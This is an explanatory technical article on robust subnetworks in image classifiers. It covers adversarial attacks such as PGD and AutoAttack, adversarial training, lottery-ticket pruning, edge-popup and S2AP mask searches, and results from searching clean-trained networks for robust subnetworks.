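# Robust subnetworks inside clean-trained and randomly initialized neural networks

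## What are robust subnetworks, and what question are they meant to answer?

A robust subnetwork is a part of a larger neural network that still classifies inputs correctly after someone has altered them slightly to cause mistakes. Researchers obtain one by deleting some of the larger network's connections and leaving the rest unchanged. Nearly all of the work concerns image classifiers. *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a review of research on shrinking networks, reports that highly robust subnetworks exist even inside networks that have no robustness themselves. *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2021) reports them inside untrained networks.

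These reports are surprising because robustness normally requires special training that takes a lot of computation. If deleting connections can make a network robust, then either the larger network already contained something robust, or the choice of which connections to delete created the robustness. Distinguishing these possibilities requires some terms, mostly from two lines of research that developed separately, one on attacks and one on pruning.

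### Adversarial examples and robust accuracy

An image classifier turns pixel values into a class label using a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights (written θ in the formulas below). Training changes the weights step by step to lower a loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are on labelled examples. An adversarial example differs very little from an input the network classifies correctly, but the network gives it a different label.

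The perturbation limit ε sets how much an attacker may change an image. In the most common convention, no single pixel value may change by more than ε (a bound on the ℓ∞ norm of the change). The usual test dataset is CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and the usual limit there is 8/255, or about 0.031. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value from 0 to 255, so the attacker may move each of the image's 3,072 values up or down by at most 8. A person normally still sees the same thing in the changed image.

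Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack at a stated ε. A network with high clean accuracy can have a robust accuracy of zero. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports clean accuracies of about 95% and 96% for two ordinary face classifiers with no defence, and 0% for both under a standard set of attacks at ε = 0.031.

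Finding an adversarial example is itself an optimization problem: hold the weights fixed and change the image so that the loss goes up. The workhorse is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Starting from an image $x$ with label $y$, usually with a little random noise added, it repeats the step

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right).$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. PGD moves every value a small distance α in that direction, and the projection Π then returns any value more than ε from the original to that limit. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps. The fast gradient sign method, an older and weaker attack, takes one large step.

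Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound, because it counts every image on which the attack failed, and an attack can fail even when the network isn't robust. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two causes of such failures in PGD. The first is the fixed step size α, which suits some networks and not others. The second is the cross-entropy loss that PGD normally maximizes. If a network is extremely confident, the gradient of this loss rounds to zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying a network's outputs by a large constant can cause this without changing any of its decisions.

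Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one using the ordinary loss and the other a loss that is unaffected by rescaling. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. Against one published defence, accuracy was 79.67% under the self-adjusting PGD with the ordinary loss and 40.22% under all four attacks. When Croce and Hein retested 49 published models, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. A PGD accuracy reported for a new kind of robust network is therefore somewhat suspect until someone has tested the network with stronger attacks.

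The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the perturbation δ that most increases the loss at the current weights. The outer part is the training, which changes the weights to reduce that maximum loss. In practice, the programmer runs PGD on each batch of images, trains on the altered images with their correct labels, and repeats. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues obtained 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same design after ordinary training. Robust accuracy was 56.1% against the one-step attack and 45.8% against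 PGD-20.

Adversarial training is slow because each weight update needs several extra gradient computations. Fu and colleagues put the slowdown at 3 to 30 times. It also seems to need large networks. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD could end up predicting the same class for every image, even when ordinary training of the same network worked well. This suggests that deleting connections would hurt robustness.

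The figures have risen over nine years of refinement, but the gap remains. *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust models with ordinary ones, lists CIFAR-10 models with clean accuracies of 82% to 94% and robust accuracies of 27% to 64% under AutoAttack at this limit. The strongest of the ten models that *Auto-ART* (2026) drew from a public leaderboard reaches 70.69%.

### Masks, and three claims about lottery tickets

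Pruning means removing weights from a network. One can describe any pruning by a mask $m$, a list of zeros and ones with one entry per weight. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry, written $m \odot \theta$, sets the weights with a zero to nothing and leaves the others alone. What remains is a subnetwork, and the full network it came from is the dense network. The remaining ratio is the share of weights kept and sparsity is the share removed, so a remaining ratio of 20% is a sparsity of 80%. (Usage in the literature varies: some papers print the share kept and call it sparsity.)

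Engineers have long pruned trained networks to save memory and computing time. Interest in subnetworks for their own sake dates from *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018), which addressed a practical puzzle. Pruning could remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without loss of accuracy, but training the small network from the start gave a worse result. Frankle and Carbin hypothesized that a dense network with random initial weights contains a subnetwork that, when trained on its own, matches the full network's test accuracy after at most the same number of training steps.

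To find such a subnetwork, Frankle and Carbin trained the dense network, deleted the weights of smallest magnitude, reset the remaining weights to their initial random values, and trained the resulting subnetwork. On a small network for handwritten digits, a subnetwork with 21% of the weights reached its lowest validation loss 38% earlier than the dense network. The same subnetwork learned far more slowly when it started from new random values. The advantage therefore came from the combination of connections and initial values, which is why they called these subnetworks winning tickets in a lottery. A winning ticket learns well but still has to be trained before it is useful.

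A year later, in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) made a stronger claim. They conjectured that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that is as accurate as a trained network of the same size, without any change to its weights. Hattie Zhou and colleagues had already noticed that some winning tickets performed better than chance before any training, and by searching for good masks directly they got a network with random weights to 65.4% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, Ramanujan and colleagues kept 30% of a large random network called Wide ResNet-50. The resulting 20.6 million random weights classified 73.3% of the test images correctly, the same as a trained ResNet-34 with 21.8 million weights. *A Survey of Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls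 such subnetworks strong lottery tickets.

"Untrained" here describes only the weights. Somebody still has to choose the mask, which determines which weights are deleted. Ramanujan and colleagues chose it by gradient descent on labelled images, so the pattern of deletions contains information about the task.

Fu and colleagues asked the strong question under attack: does a random network contain a subnetwork that is accurate on adversarial examples, again with no weight changed? They call such a subnetwork a robust scratch ticket. Their search objective is the formula for adversarial training with one alteration:

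$$\min_{m}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\left(f(m \odot \theta,\, x_i+\delta),\, y_i\right) \quad \text{with at most } k \text{ weights kept.}$$

Here $f$ is the network and ℓ is the loss. The inner attack is the same as before, but the outer minimum is over masks, with θ fixed at its random values. This is called an adversarial mask search. θ can also be the weights of a clean-trained network, meaning one that has finished ordinary training on unmodified images, in which case the search selects which of its connections to keep.

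The names can be confusing because the "robust lottery ticket hypothesis" is a different claim. According to *Efficient Adversarial Training with Robust Early-Bird Tickets* (2022), the hypothesis is that some subnetworks can be trained to match the full model's performance with better robustness. This extends Frankle and Carbin's claim to robustness, and the robustness comes from training the weights.

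### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives an influential explanation of why accurate networks are so easy to fool. Its dataset experiments suggested that ordinary classifiers rely on patterns that do predict the label but that a tiny perturbation can reverse. The paper's definitions are now widely used in the field.

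Take a problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns an input into a real number. It could measure how furry an image is, or something that no person would think to name. For convenience, rescale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho,$$

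which means that on average it takes the same sign as the label. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if this remains true after the worst perturbation in the permitted set Δ:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma.$$

A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first condition with ρ clearly above zero but fails the second for every γ ≥ 0. An attacker can then make its average agreement with the label negative, so it becomes evidence for the wrong class.

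Whether a feature is useful depends on the task, which here is assigning labels. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) scored robust and non-robust features on CIFAR-10 across four ways of learning from images, one of which was supervised classification. The worst score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. But non-robust features are still useful to a classifier trained on labels, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) reports that they are widespread in medical images too.

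Ilyas and colleagues model a classifier as a weighted vote. It computes the features in some set $F$, multiplies each by a weight $w_f$, adds a constant $b$, and takes the sign of the total. The simplest training loss is then

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y \cdot \left(b + \sum_{f \in F} w_f\, f(x)\right)\right].$$

When this expression is multiplied out, each feature enters only through $w_f\,\mathbb{E}[y \cdot f(x)]$, its weight times its usefulness, and γ does not appear. Two features with equal ρ are therefore interchangeable in this loss, even if one survives every permitted attack and the other survives none. Ordinary training thus does not favor robust features, and it encourages the use of non-robust ones as well if they add accuracy. Adversarial training puts the worst-case perturbation inside the loss, which makes the loss depend on how robust the features are.

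*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) gives an earlier, extreme example. Each input consists of one strong number $x_1$, equal to the label with probability 0.95 and to its opposite otherwise, and $d$ weak numbers, each drawn from a bell curve with variance one whose mean is a small η times the label. With $d$ = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak number has the right sign about 51% of the time. But the average of the weak numbers has mean 0.03 in the direction of the label and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right more than 99.8% of the time, compared with 95% for the strong number. If an attacker shifts every number by 0.06 against the label, the mean of the average moves to 0.03 in the wrong direction and its accuracy falls to almost nothing. The strong number is always +1 or −1, so it keeps its sign and is still right 95%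 of the time.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that in this model, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy once the attacker may shift each number by 2η. They also proved that training a standard linear classifier with the ordinary loss gives above 99% clean accuracy and below 1% robust accuracy, while training it with the adversarial loss gives 95% on both. Real images may not behave like this, but the model lets us state the question about subnetworks exactly.

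One classifier for this data averages the weak numbers and ignores $x_1$. A second adds $x_1$ to that average with a weight of 0.01. Both are right on about 99.9% of clean inputs. Under the attack, the first is right on about 0.1% of inputs and the second on about 2%, because a contribution of 0.01 cannot outweigh an average that has moved to −0.03. The two look about equally broken in these tests, but deleting the weak numbers from the second leaves a classifier that depends on $x_1$ alone and is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. No deletion can make the first robust, because it gives $x_1$ no weight.

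A real network that adversarial examples fool might lack robust features, or it might have them while its other features have more influence on the output. Robust subnetworks look like evidence for the second explanation, but how strong that evidence is depends on what it means for a network to "have" a feature.

### Three meanings of "present"

A robust feature can be present in the data. Ilyas and colleagues define it, without reference to any network, as a function of the input that keeps its correlation with the label under attack. To keep this sense separate, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, use "pattern" for the information in the images and "feature" for a network's way of measuring it. Few would dispute that CIFAR-10 contains robust features, since adversarially trained networks classify its images far better than chance under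 attack and must be using such features to do so. But the data would contain them even if every clean-trained network ignored them.

A network can also be said to contain a feature if one of its units computes it. Most authors use this sense, and they usually look at the penultimate layer, whose outputs the last layer weights and adds up, much as in the voting model. One can test whether such a feature is robust by attacking a single unit and checking whether its output still correlates with the label. Springer and colleagues argue that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the same patterns that robust features pick up, such as a cat's whiskers, so the two kinds need not sit in separate parts of a network.

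Features don't have to be units, either. In *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, Tsilivis and Kempe (2022) split the output of very wide networks into a sum of functions derived from the mathematics of how such networks learn. Ordinary classifiers depended on both robust and non-robust functions, which is consistent with the outvoting story. However, keeping only the robust functions did not produce a robust classifier. At least for networks and features of this kind, that counts against the simplest version of the story, in which the robust part is complete and only needs the rest to be removed.

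In the third sense, a robust classifier is present if deleting some of the network's weights produces it, which a mask search tests directly. The second and third senses coincide in the example with $x_1$, but they can differ in a network with several layers. Suppose a hidden unit adds $x_1$ to a large multiple of the weak average and passes on the sum, and nothing else in the network takes $x_1$ as input. Then no unit computes a robust feature, but deleting this unit's connections to the weak numbers makes it compute one. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related looseness in their own definitions, under which a useful robust feature mixed with a useless brittle one can count as a single useful, non-robust feature. A mask that removed the brittle part would make the feature robust without changing any of the remaining weights.

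Deleting weights can create robustness as well as uncover it. A network with millions of weights has an enormous number of possible masks, and each defines a different function of the image. The random network is the extreme case, because no training has tied its units to the labels. A robust subnetwork inside it is present in the third sense, but there is no particular reason to expect robust features in the second sense.

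## How can a search find a robust subnetwork without changing any weight?

There are too many masks to try one by one, since a layer of only 1,000 weights has about $10^{299}$ masks that keep half of them. Gradient descent can't search over the masks directly because it adjusts quantities a little at a time, and a mask entry must be either zero or one. The usual solution is to give every weight a score, which is a real number that gradient descent can adjust. The weights with the highest scores make up the subnetwork.

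### Scores in place of weights

With scores, the objective of the adversarial mask search becomes

$$\min_{s}\; \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\left(f(M(s,k) \odot \theta,\; x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i\right),$$

where $M(s,k)$ is the mask with a one for each of the $k$ highest scores in $s$ and a zero everywhere else. The weights θ stay fixed, as before.

Ramanujan and colleagues designed this method, called edge-popup, for unmodified images. Sehwag, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *HYDRA*, gave it an adversarial loss and used it to prune trained networks, and Fu and colleagues then ran it on random ones. For each batch of images the search does the following:

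1. It keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores and sets the others to zero.
2. It runs PGD against this subnetwork to produce a perturbed copy of each image.
3. It computes the subnetwork's loss on the perturbed copies.
4. It moves every score one step in the direction that should lower this loss.

The fourth step needs a trick. A small change in one score usually leaves the ranking as it was, so the mask and the loss stay the same and the true gradient is zero. Edge-popup therefore uses a straight-through estimator. When it computes the gradient, it treats the top-$k$ step as the identity, as if the network multiplied each weight by its score instead of by a zero or a one. For a weight $w_{uv}$ on the connection from unit $u$ to unit $v$, the update is

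$$s_{uv} \leftarrow s_{uv} - \alpha\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\, w_{uv} Z_u,$$

where $Z_u$ is the output of $u$, $I_v$ is the total input to $v$ and α is the step size. The product $w_{uv} Z_u$ is what the connection contributes to the input of $v$, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss rises when that input rises. So the score goes up if the contribution pushes the loss down.

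The same formula applies whether or not the mask currently keeps the weight. For a removed weight, $w_{uv} Z_u$ is the contribution it would make if it were restored. The program can calculate this because it still stores the weight. Without these updates, a removed weight's score would never change, and the weight could return only if the scores of kept weights fell below its own.

### A worked example

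For example, a one-layer network might have four fixed weights, $(0.2, 1, 1, 1)$, and output the weighted sum of its inputs. The input is $x = (1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1)$ with label +1, and an attacker may change each input number by up to ε = 0.2. The margin is the label times the output, so a positive margin means a correct answer.

The dense network has a clean margin of 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.5. An attacker who lowers all four numbers reduces the margin by 0.2 × (0.2 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 0.64, to −0.14. Keeping only the first weight gives a margin of 0.2 on the clean input and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 under attack. Keeping any other single weight gives 0.1 on the clean input and −0.1 under attack.

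Now suppose the search keeps one weight, with starting scores $(0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2)$ and step size 1. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, the logistic loss, where $z$ is the margin under attack. The update rule adds $w_i x'_i/(1+e^{z})$ to the score of weight $i$, where $x'$ is the perturbed input. We assume that the attacker changes only the input numbers the subnetwork uses, because changing the others would not affect the loss.

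| Pass | Scores at the start of the pass | Weight kept | Perturbed input | Margin | Changes to the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1000, 0.4000, 0.3000, 0.2000 | 2 | (1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.10 | +0.1050, −0.0525, +0.0525, +0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.2050, 0.3475, 0.3525, 0.2525 | 3 | (1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1) | −0.10 | +0.1050, +0.0525, −0.0525, +0.0525 |
| 3 | 0.3100, 0.4000, 0.3000, 0.3050 | 2 | (1, −0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | −0.10 | +0.1050, −0.0525, +0.0525, +0.0525 |
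| 4 | 0.4150, 0.3475, 0.3525, 0.3575 | 1 | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.16 | +0.0736, +0.0460, +0.0460, +0.0460 |

The first weight's score rises from last place to first, although the weight does not contribute to the network's output during the first three passes. This is possible only because the search also updates the scores of removed weights. Once the weight is selected, its score grows faster than the others on every later pass (0.16 against 0.10, each multiplied by the same factor), so it stays selected.

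The search switches between weights 2 and 3 because the attacker only targets the weight in use, so each weak weight looks helpful while it is out of the network and harmful once it is back in. This can stop the search from settling. If the first weight were 0.1 instead of 0.2, keeping it alone would still be the only robust choice, with a margin of 0.08 under attack. But the search would select it on the seventh pass and drop it on the eighth, because the other weights would each appear to contribute 0.1. The problem is probably milder in a real network, where thousands of kept weights use the same pixels, so the attack perturbs nearly every pixel.

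Ramanujan and colleagues proved a result that seems to rule out pointless switching. Suppose that one weight into a unit replaces another after an update. The newcomer's score was lower before the update and is higher after it, so it must have risen by more. By the update rule, this means that

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial I_v}\left(w_{\text{new}} Z_{\text{new}} - w_{\text{old}} Z_{\text{old}}\right) < 0.$$

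The left side estimates, to first order, how much the swap changes the loss. So every swap lowers the loss on the current batch if the loss is smooth enough for the estimate to hold. But the proof assumes fixed inputs, and in an adversarial search the inputs change with the mask. When weight 3 replaces weight 2 in the table, the margin on the existing perturbed input rises from −0.1 to 0.1, but it returns to −0.1 after the attacker adapts to the new mask.

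In this example, a search on the unperturbed input would also end at the first weight, because that weight's contribution of 0.2 is the largest even without an attack, but it would not get there until its eighth pass. The two objectives would differ more if the search could also choose how many weights to keep, since the clean margin is highest with all four weights and the attacked margin is highest with only the first.

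### Starting scores

Ramanujan and colleagues started from random scores. Sehwag and colleagues found that this worked poorly when they wanted to delete 90% or more of a trained network, and they set the starting scores from the weights themselves. For layer $i$ the formula is

$$s_i^{(0)} = \sqrt{\frac{6}{\text{fan-in}_i}} \times \frac{\theta_i}{\max |\theta_i|},$$

where fan-in is the number of inputs that each unit in the layer receives. The search ranks scores by absolute value, so it begins with the mask that keeps the largest weights, which is what ordinary magnitude pruning would choose, and improves on it from there.

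The test network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 15.3 million weights that had first been adversarially trained on CIFAR-10. At 99% sparsity, after a final round of adversarial training on the remaining weights, the scaled starting scores gave 73.2% clean and 41.7% robust accuracy. Four kinds of random starting scores gave 65% to 66% clean and 36% to 37% robust accuracy, only slightly better than magnitude pruning with no search (63.2% and 34.1%).

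At 99% sparsity and before any retraining, including the square root raised the mask's clean accuracy from 57.9% to 66.8% and its robust accuracy from 31.6% to 35.8%. Multiplying all the scores in a layer by a constant doesn't change their ranking, but it does change how easily an update can alter that ranking, which is probably why the square root helps. In the larger layers of VGG-16, each unit has 4,608 inputs, which makes the factor about 0.036, so an update of a given size is about 28 times as large relative to the scores. The exact constant matters little, since replacing the 6 with 4 or 10 lowered robust accuracy by only 0.1 percentage points.

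This evidence comes from adversarially trained networks, where a large weight probably already helps against attacks. In a clean-trained network, a large weight may just as well serve a non-robust feature. The formula doesn't help in the random networks that Fu and colleagues mostly used, because all the weights in a layer have the same magnitude and only their signs are random, so their scores would all start with the same absolute value.

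### How many weights to keep in each layer

The researcher usually picks the number of weights to keep, $k$, in advance, and a bad choice can make the task impossible. In the four-weight example, the best mask that keeps two weights has a margin of 0.06 under attack. Every mask that keeps three weights fails, and the best of them has a margin of −0.04. The objective allows a mask to keep fewer than $k$ weights, but the top-$k$ rule always keeps exactly $k$.

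In a deep network, the share of weights to keep must be set for each layer. Fu and colleagues used the same share in every layer for simplicity. Sehwag and colleagues did too, to prevent the search from mostly pruning the fully connected layers, which hold the most parameters. HARP, a 2023 method by Zhao and Wressnegger, instead learns each layer's share, or budget, along with the scores. In *S2AP*, Piras, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran both kinds of search on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and tested the masks with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 before any retraining. At 80% sparsity, robust accuracy was 48.6% with HYDRA's equal budgets and 48.9% with HARP's learned ones. At 99% sparsity, it was 35.2% with HYDRA and 41.0% with HARP. HARP's loss has extra terms, so the budgets may not explain the whole gap, but equal budgets seem harmless only when many weights remain.

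*Double-Scoring* (Christopherson, Colgrove and colleagues, 2026) argues that these budgets are the main obstacle in edge-popup generally. Even a toy network with 950 weights in three layers has more than 18 million combinations of layer budgets, and no theory determines which is right. The paper's method gives each layer twice as many scores as it has weights, half for the real weights and half for dummies. The search always keeps the top half of the combined list. The dummies it keeps have no effect on the network, but each one takes the place of a real weight. The rule is the same for every layer, yet a layer can keep any number of its real weights, from none to all.

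Christopherson and colleagues tested this on random networks and FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. At a requested sparsity of 90%, double-scoring reached 82.7% accuracy and edge-popup 77.7%, but double-scoring had removed only 81.3% of the weights. When it removed 90%, its accuracy was 78.0%, and the difference from edge-popup was within the variation between runs. So double-scoring's main benefit in this test was that nobody had to choose the budgets. Its design allows an adversarial loss, but the test used unperturbed images, and whether it would choose good budgets under attack is an open question.

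### The choice of attack

The search selects only against the perturbations it uses, so a weak attack can leave weaknesses in the mask. Fu and colleagues compared seven-step PGD, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), and FGSM with a random start. Searches with all three attacks found robust subnetworks in a random ResNet-18, but the masks from seven-step PGD were consistently more robust at the same remaining ratio. On ImageNet, where every extra step adds a lot of computation, they used FGSM with a random start.

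Sehwag and colleagues also ran their search without using an attack for the inner maximum, using losses that put a provable upper limit on the harm any allowed perturbation can do. In principle, any loss that can be used to train weights for robustness can also guide the choice of a mask.

### Why the mask is unstable, and how S2AP steadies it

A mask depends only on the ranking of the scores, so tiny changes to scores near the cutoff can change which weights it keeps. After the first pass in the table, the scores of weights 2 and 3 differ by 0.005. Lowering the higher score and raising the lower one by 0.003 each would swap which weight is selected and give a different network. The larger layers of VGG-16 have more than two million weights each, so many scores lie close to the cutoff, and one modest update can move many of them across it in both directions. The loss can then jump even though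 no score has changed much.

S2AP, which Piras and colleagues published in October 2025, addresses this by choosing scores that still give a low loss after a small, unfavourable change. It adds a second maximum to the objective:

$$\min_{s}\; \max_{\|z_l\| \le \gamma \|s_l\|}\; \hat{L}\left(\theta \odot M(s+z,\,k)\right).$$

Here $\hat{L}$ is the loss on adversarial examples, $z$ is a perturbation of the scores, and the limit on $z$ in each layer $l$ is proportional to the size of that layer's scores. In the experiments γ was between 0.001 and 0.0075, so the perturbation was less than 1% of the scores.

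The search first attacks the images as usual. It then perturbs the scores with one gradient step in the direction that raises the loss, shrinking the step wherever it exceeds the limit. Next it computes the gradient at the perturbed scores, uses it to update them, and subtracts the perturbation so that only the update remains. If a low loss depends on a few scores staying just above the cutoff, the perturbation tends to push them below it, and the update moves the scores away from that arrangement. The search also stores the mask with the lowest loss so far and returns it at the end, so a good mask isn't lost if later updates change it.

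S2AP's gains vary a lot. In an adversarially trained VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, it raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 20.5% to 29.7% with HYDRA's mask and from 24.2% to 36.4% with HARP's, before any retraining. In a ResNet-18 at 80% sparsity, it added 0.4 percentage points with HYDRA, less than the variation between runs, and in several other settings it made the mask slightly worse. The large gains therefore come mainly where very few weights remain and keeping the wrong ones does the most damage.

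Perturbing the scores also worked better than perturbing the weights, an older technique for making adversarial training more reliable. With HYDRA in ResNet-18 at 99% sparsity, robust accuracy was 36.7% with perturbed scores, 35.2% with no perturbation and 34.3% with perturbed weights. This fits the idea that the problem is in the ranking. The direct evidence that S2AP makes the mask steadier is a little weaker. Piras and colleagues counted how many entries of each later mask differed from the first one, and S2AP generally reduced this number. But the count would be zero for a search that never changed its first mask, so it can't distinguish stability from a lack of progress.

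### Other recent searches

Piras and colleagues tested S2AP mostly with an adversarial loss, including on untrained networks. Most other new searches come from research on clean accuracy, and some of them don't keep every weight fixed. *Randomly Initialized Subnetworks with Iterative Weight Recycling* (2023) describes several earlier variants of edge-popup. One of them, iterative randomization, draws new random values for some weights during the search, so the random network can be narrower. Another, Biprop, searches for subnetworks whose weights take only two values.

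Two newer methods try to avoid the straight-through estimator. Both learn a probability that each weight is in the network, an idea Hattie Zhou and colleagues used before edge-popup. Ramanujan and colleagues had abandoned it because sampling from a large network would rarely produce the same subnetwork twice, which makes the gradients noisy. The newer methods reduce this problem by letting a weight be partly present during the search.

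In the method that Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026) present in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, each weight has a gate

$$z = \max(0,\, \min(1,\, \mu + \epsilon)),$$

where μ is a learned number and ϵ is fresh random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. The network multiplies the weight by the gate, which can take any value from 0 to 1. The noise lets a closed gate reopen now and then, so its μ still receives a gradient. A penalty on the expected number of open gates makes the network sparse, and no one has to set a budget for each layer. At the end the noise disappears and the mask keeps the weights whose μ is above zero.

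Tsayag and Lindenbaum report 88% clean accuracy at 90.5% sparsity for a randomly initialized Wide ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, and the same accuracy for edge-popup at 50% sparsity. They give no edge-popup result near 90% sparsity, so we can't tell how much accuracy it would lose there. They used only the ordinary loss. In an adversarial version, PGD could attack either the network with noisy, half-open gates or the network with the final mask, and robustness in the first may not carry over to the second.

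Arora and Teuscher (2025) use a similar relaxation in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search* to find subnetworks that they then train. They object that the straight-through estimator gives biased gradients and can leave many weights that the search never considers. The update rule covers removed weights too, but the update is a product, so it is zero whenever one of its factors is zero. A unit's output may be stuck at zero if the mask has cut the unit off from everything before it, and the derivative is zero if the mask has cut it off from everything after it. In both cases the scores around the unit stop changing. This is rare when half the weights remain, but common when only one or two in a hundred do.

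Arora and Teuscher's figures for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 1.44% of the weights are consistent with this. After training, the subnetwork from edge-popup had an accuracy of 10%, which is chance level with ten classes. The one from Gem-Miner, an edge-popup variant without fixed layer budgets, reached 77.9%, and the one from their own search reached 80.3%. Their search works best when its loss measures how far the subnetwork's outputs are from those of the dense network. This loss would be a poor choice for finding a robust subnetwork, because a mask that reproduces the behaviour of a clean-trained network will tend to reproduce its mistakes under attack too. An adversarial loss could replace it, but the published comparisons are of clean accuracy.

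### What the search costs

Fu and colleagues ran their search on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs (passes through the training images) with seven-step PGD. Each batch needed seven gradient computations for the attack and an eighth for the scores. With 50,000 training images, this comes to 64 million forward and backward passes of an image through the network, eight times as many as ordinary training of the same length. Adversarially training the weights with the same attack for the same number of epochs would need just as many. On ImageNet, the search took 100 epochs with the one-step attack. *Peek-a-Boo* says edge-popup takes a lot of computation even on ordinary images, which require no attack.

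Piras and colleagues measured 3.3 hours for twenty epochs of search on ResNet-18, using a ten-step attack and one professional graphics card. S2AP increased this to 4.0 hours. At the same speed, 160 epochs with seven steps would take about 19 hours, though the two set-ups differ in other ways. High sparsity doesn't reduce the search's computation in the standard implementation, which computes a score update for every weight, including the removed ones. Any reduction comes later, when someone uses the finished subnetwork.

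HYDRA's search is much shorter, taking 20 epochs on CIFAR-10, and most of its benefit appears within the first five. But Sehwag and colleagues normally ran it between 100 epochs of adversarial training and another 100 epochs of retraining, so much of the learning happened before the search began, whereas a search in a random network starts with untrained weights.

Fu and colleagues use "without any model training" to mean only that the weights are not trained. The search still needs many labelled images. Sehwag and colleagues varied the number of images available to the search at 99% sparsity and found that small samples hardly improved on magnitude pruning. Robust accuracy began to rise substantially only at about 5,000 images, a tenth of the training set, and kept improving with more images.

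## What has been found inside networks trained only on clean data?

In 2020, Sehwag and colleagues ran an adversarial mask search inside an ordinarily trained network with a robust accuracy of zero. The search was part of a larger experiment with VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, which combined three ways of training the dense network with three goals for the search. Each search removed half of the weights, with no retraining afterwards. Most researchers retrain a network after pruning it, and *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness* concludes that skipping this step strongly weakens robustness.

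### The cross-objective experiment

Sehwag and colleagues trained one dense network on clean images, one by adversarial training at ε = 8/255, and one by randomized smoothing, which aims for provable robustness. In each network they searched for one subnetwork with high clean accuracy, one with high robust accuracy at ε = 8/255, and one with high certified accuracy at ε = 2/255. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which a proof guarantees the correct label.

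| Training of the dense network | Result of the dense network | Subnetwork for clean accuracy | Subnetwork for robust accuracy | Subnetwork for certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 95.0% clean | 95.0% | 43.5% | 53.0% |
| Adversarial training | 51.9% robust | 94.1% | 51.4% | 63.6% |
| Randomized smoothing | 61.1% certified | 93.7% | 48.8% | 60.7% |

PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts fooled the clean-trained network on every test image that it had classified correctly, but a subnetwork made of half the same weights withstood this attack on 43.5% of the images. With adversarial training, the dense network withstood it on 51.9%.

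The comparison with 51.9% may be too strict. Sehwag and colleagues followed a recipe for adversarial training that adds 500,000 images to the 50,000 in the CIFAR-10 training set. The extra images are unlabeled, so a classifier guesses their labels. Sehwag and colleagues don't say outright whether the mask search used these images too. It seems to have, since they write that its settings were similar to those of the earlier training, except for the learning rate and the number of epochs.

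The answer matters because another experiment in the same paper used a VGG-16 trained with Mądry and colleagues' original method, which needs no extra images, and its robust accuracy was 44.2%. If the search used only the standard training set, the subnetwork of the clean-trained network was within a percentage point of a dense network trained adversarially on the same images. If the search used all 550,000, the fair comparison is with 51.9%, and the subnetwork was 8.4 points behind. (The two training methods also use different losses, so the extra images may not explain the whole difference between 44.2% and 51.9%.)

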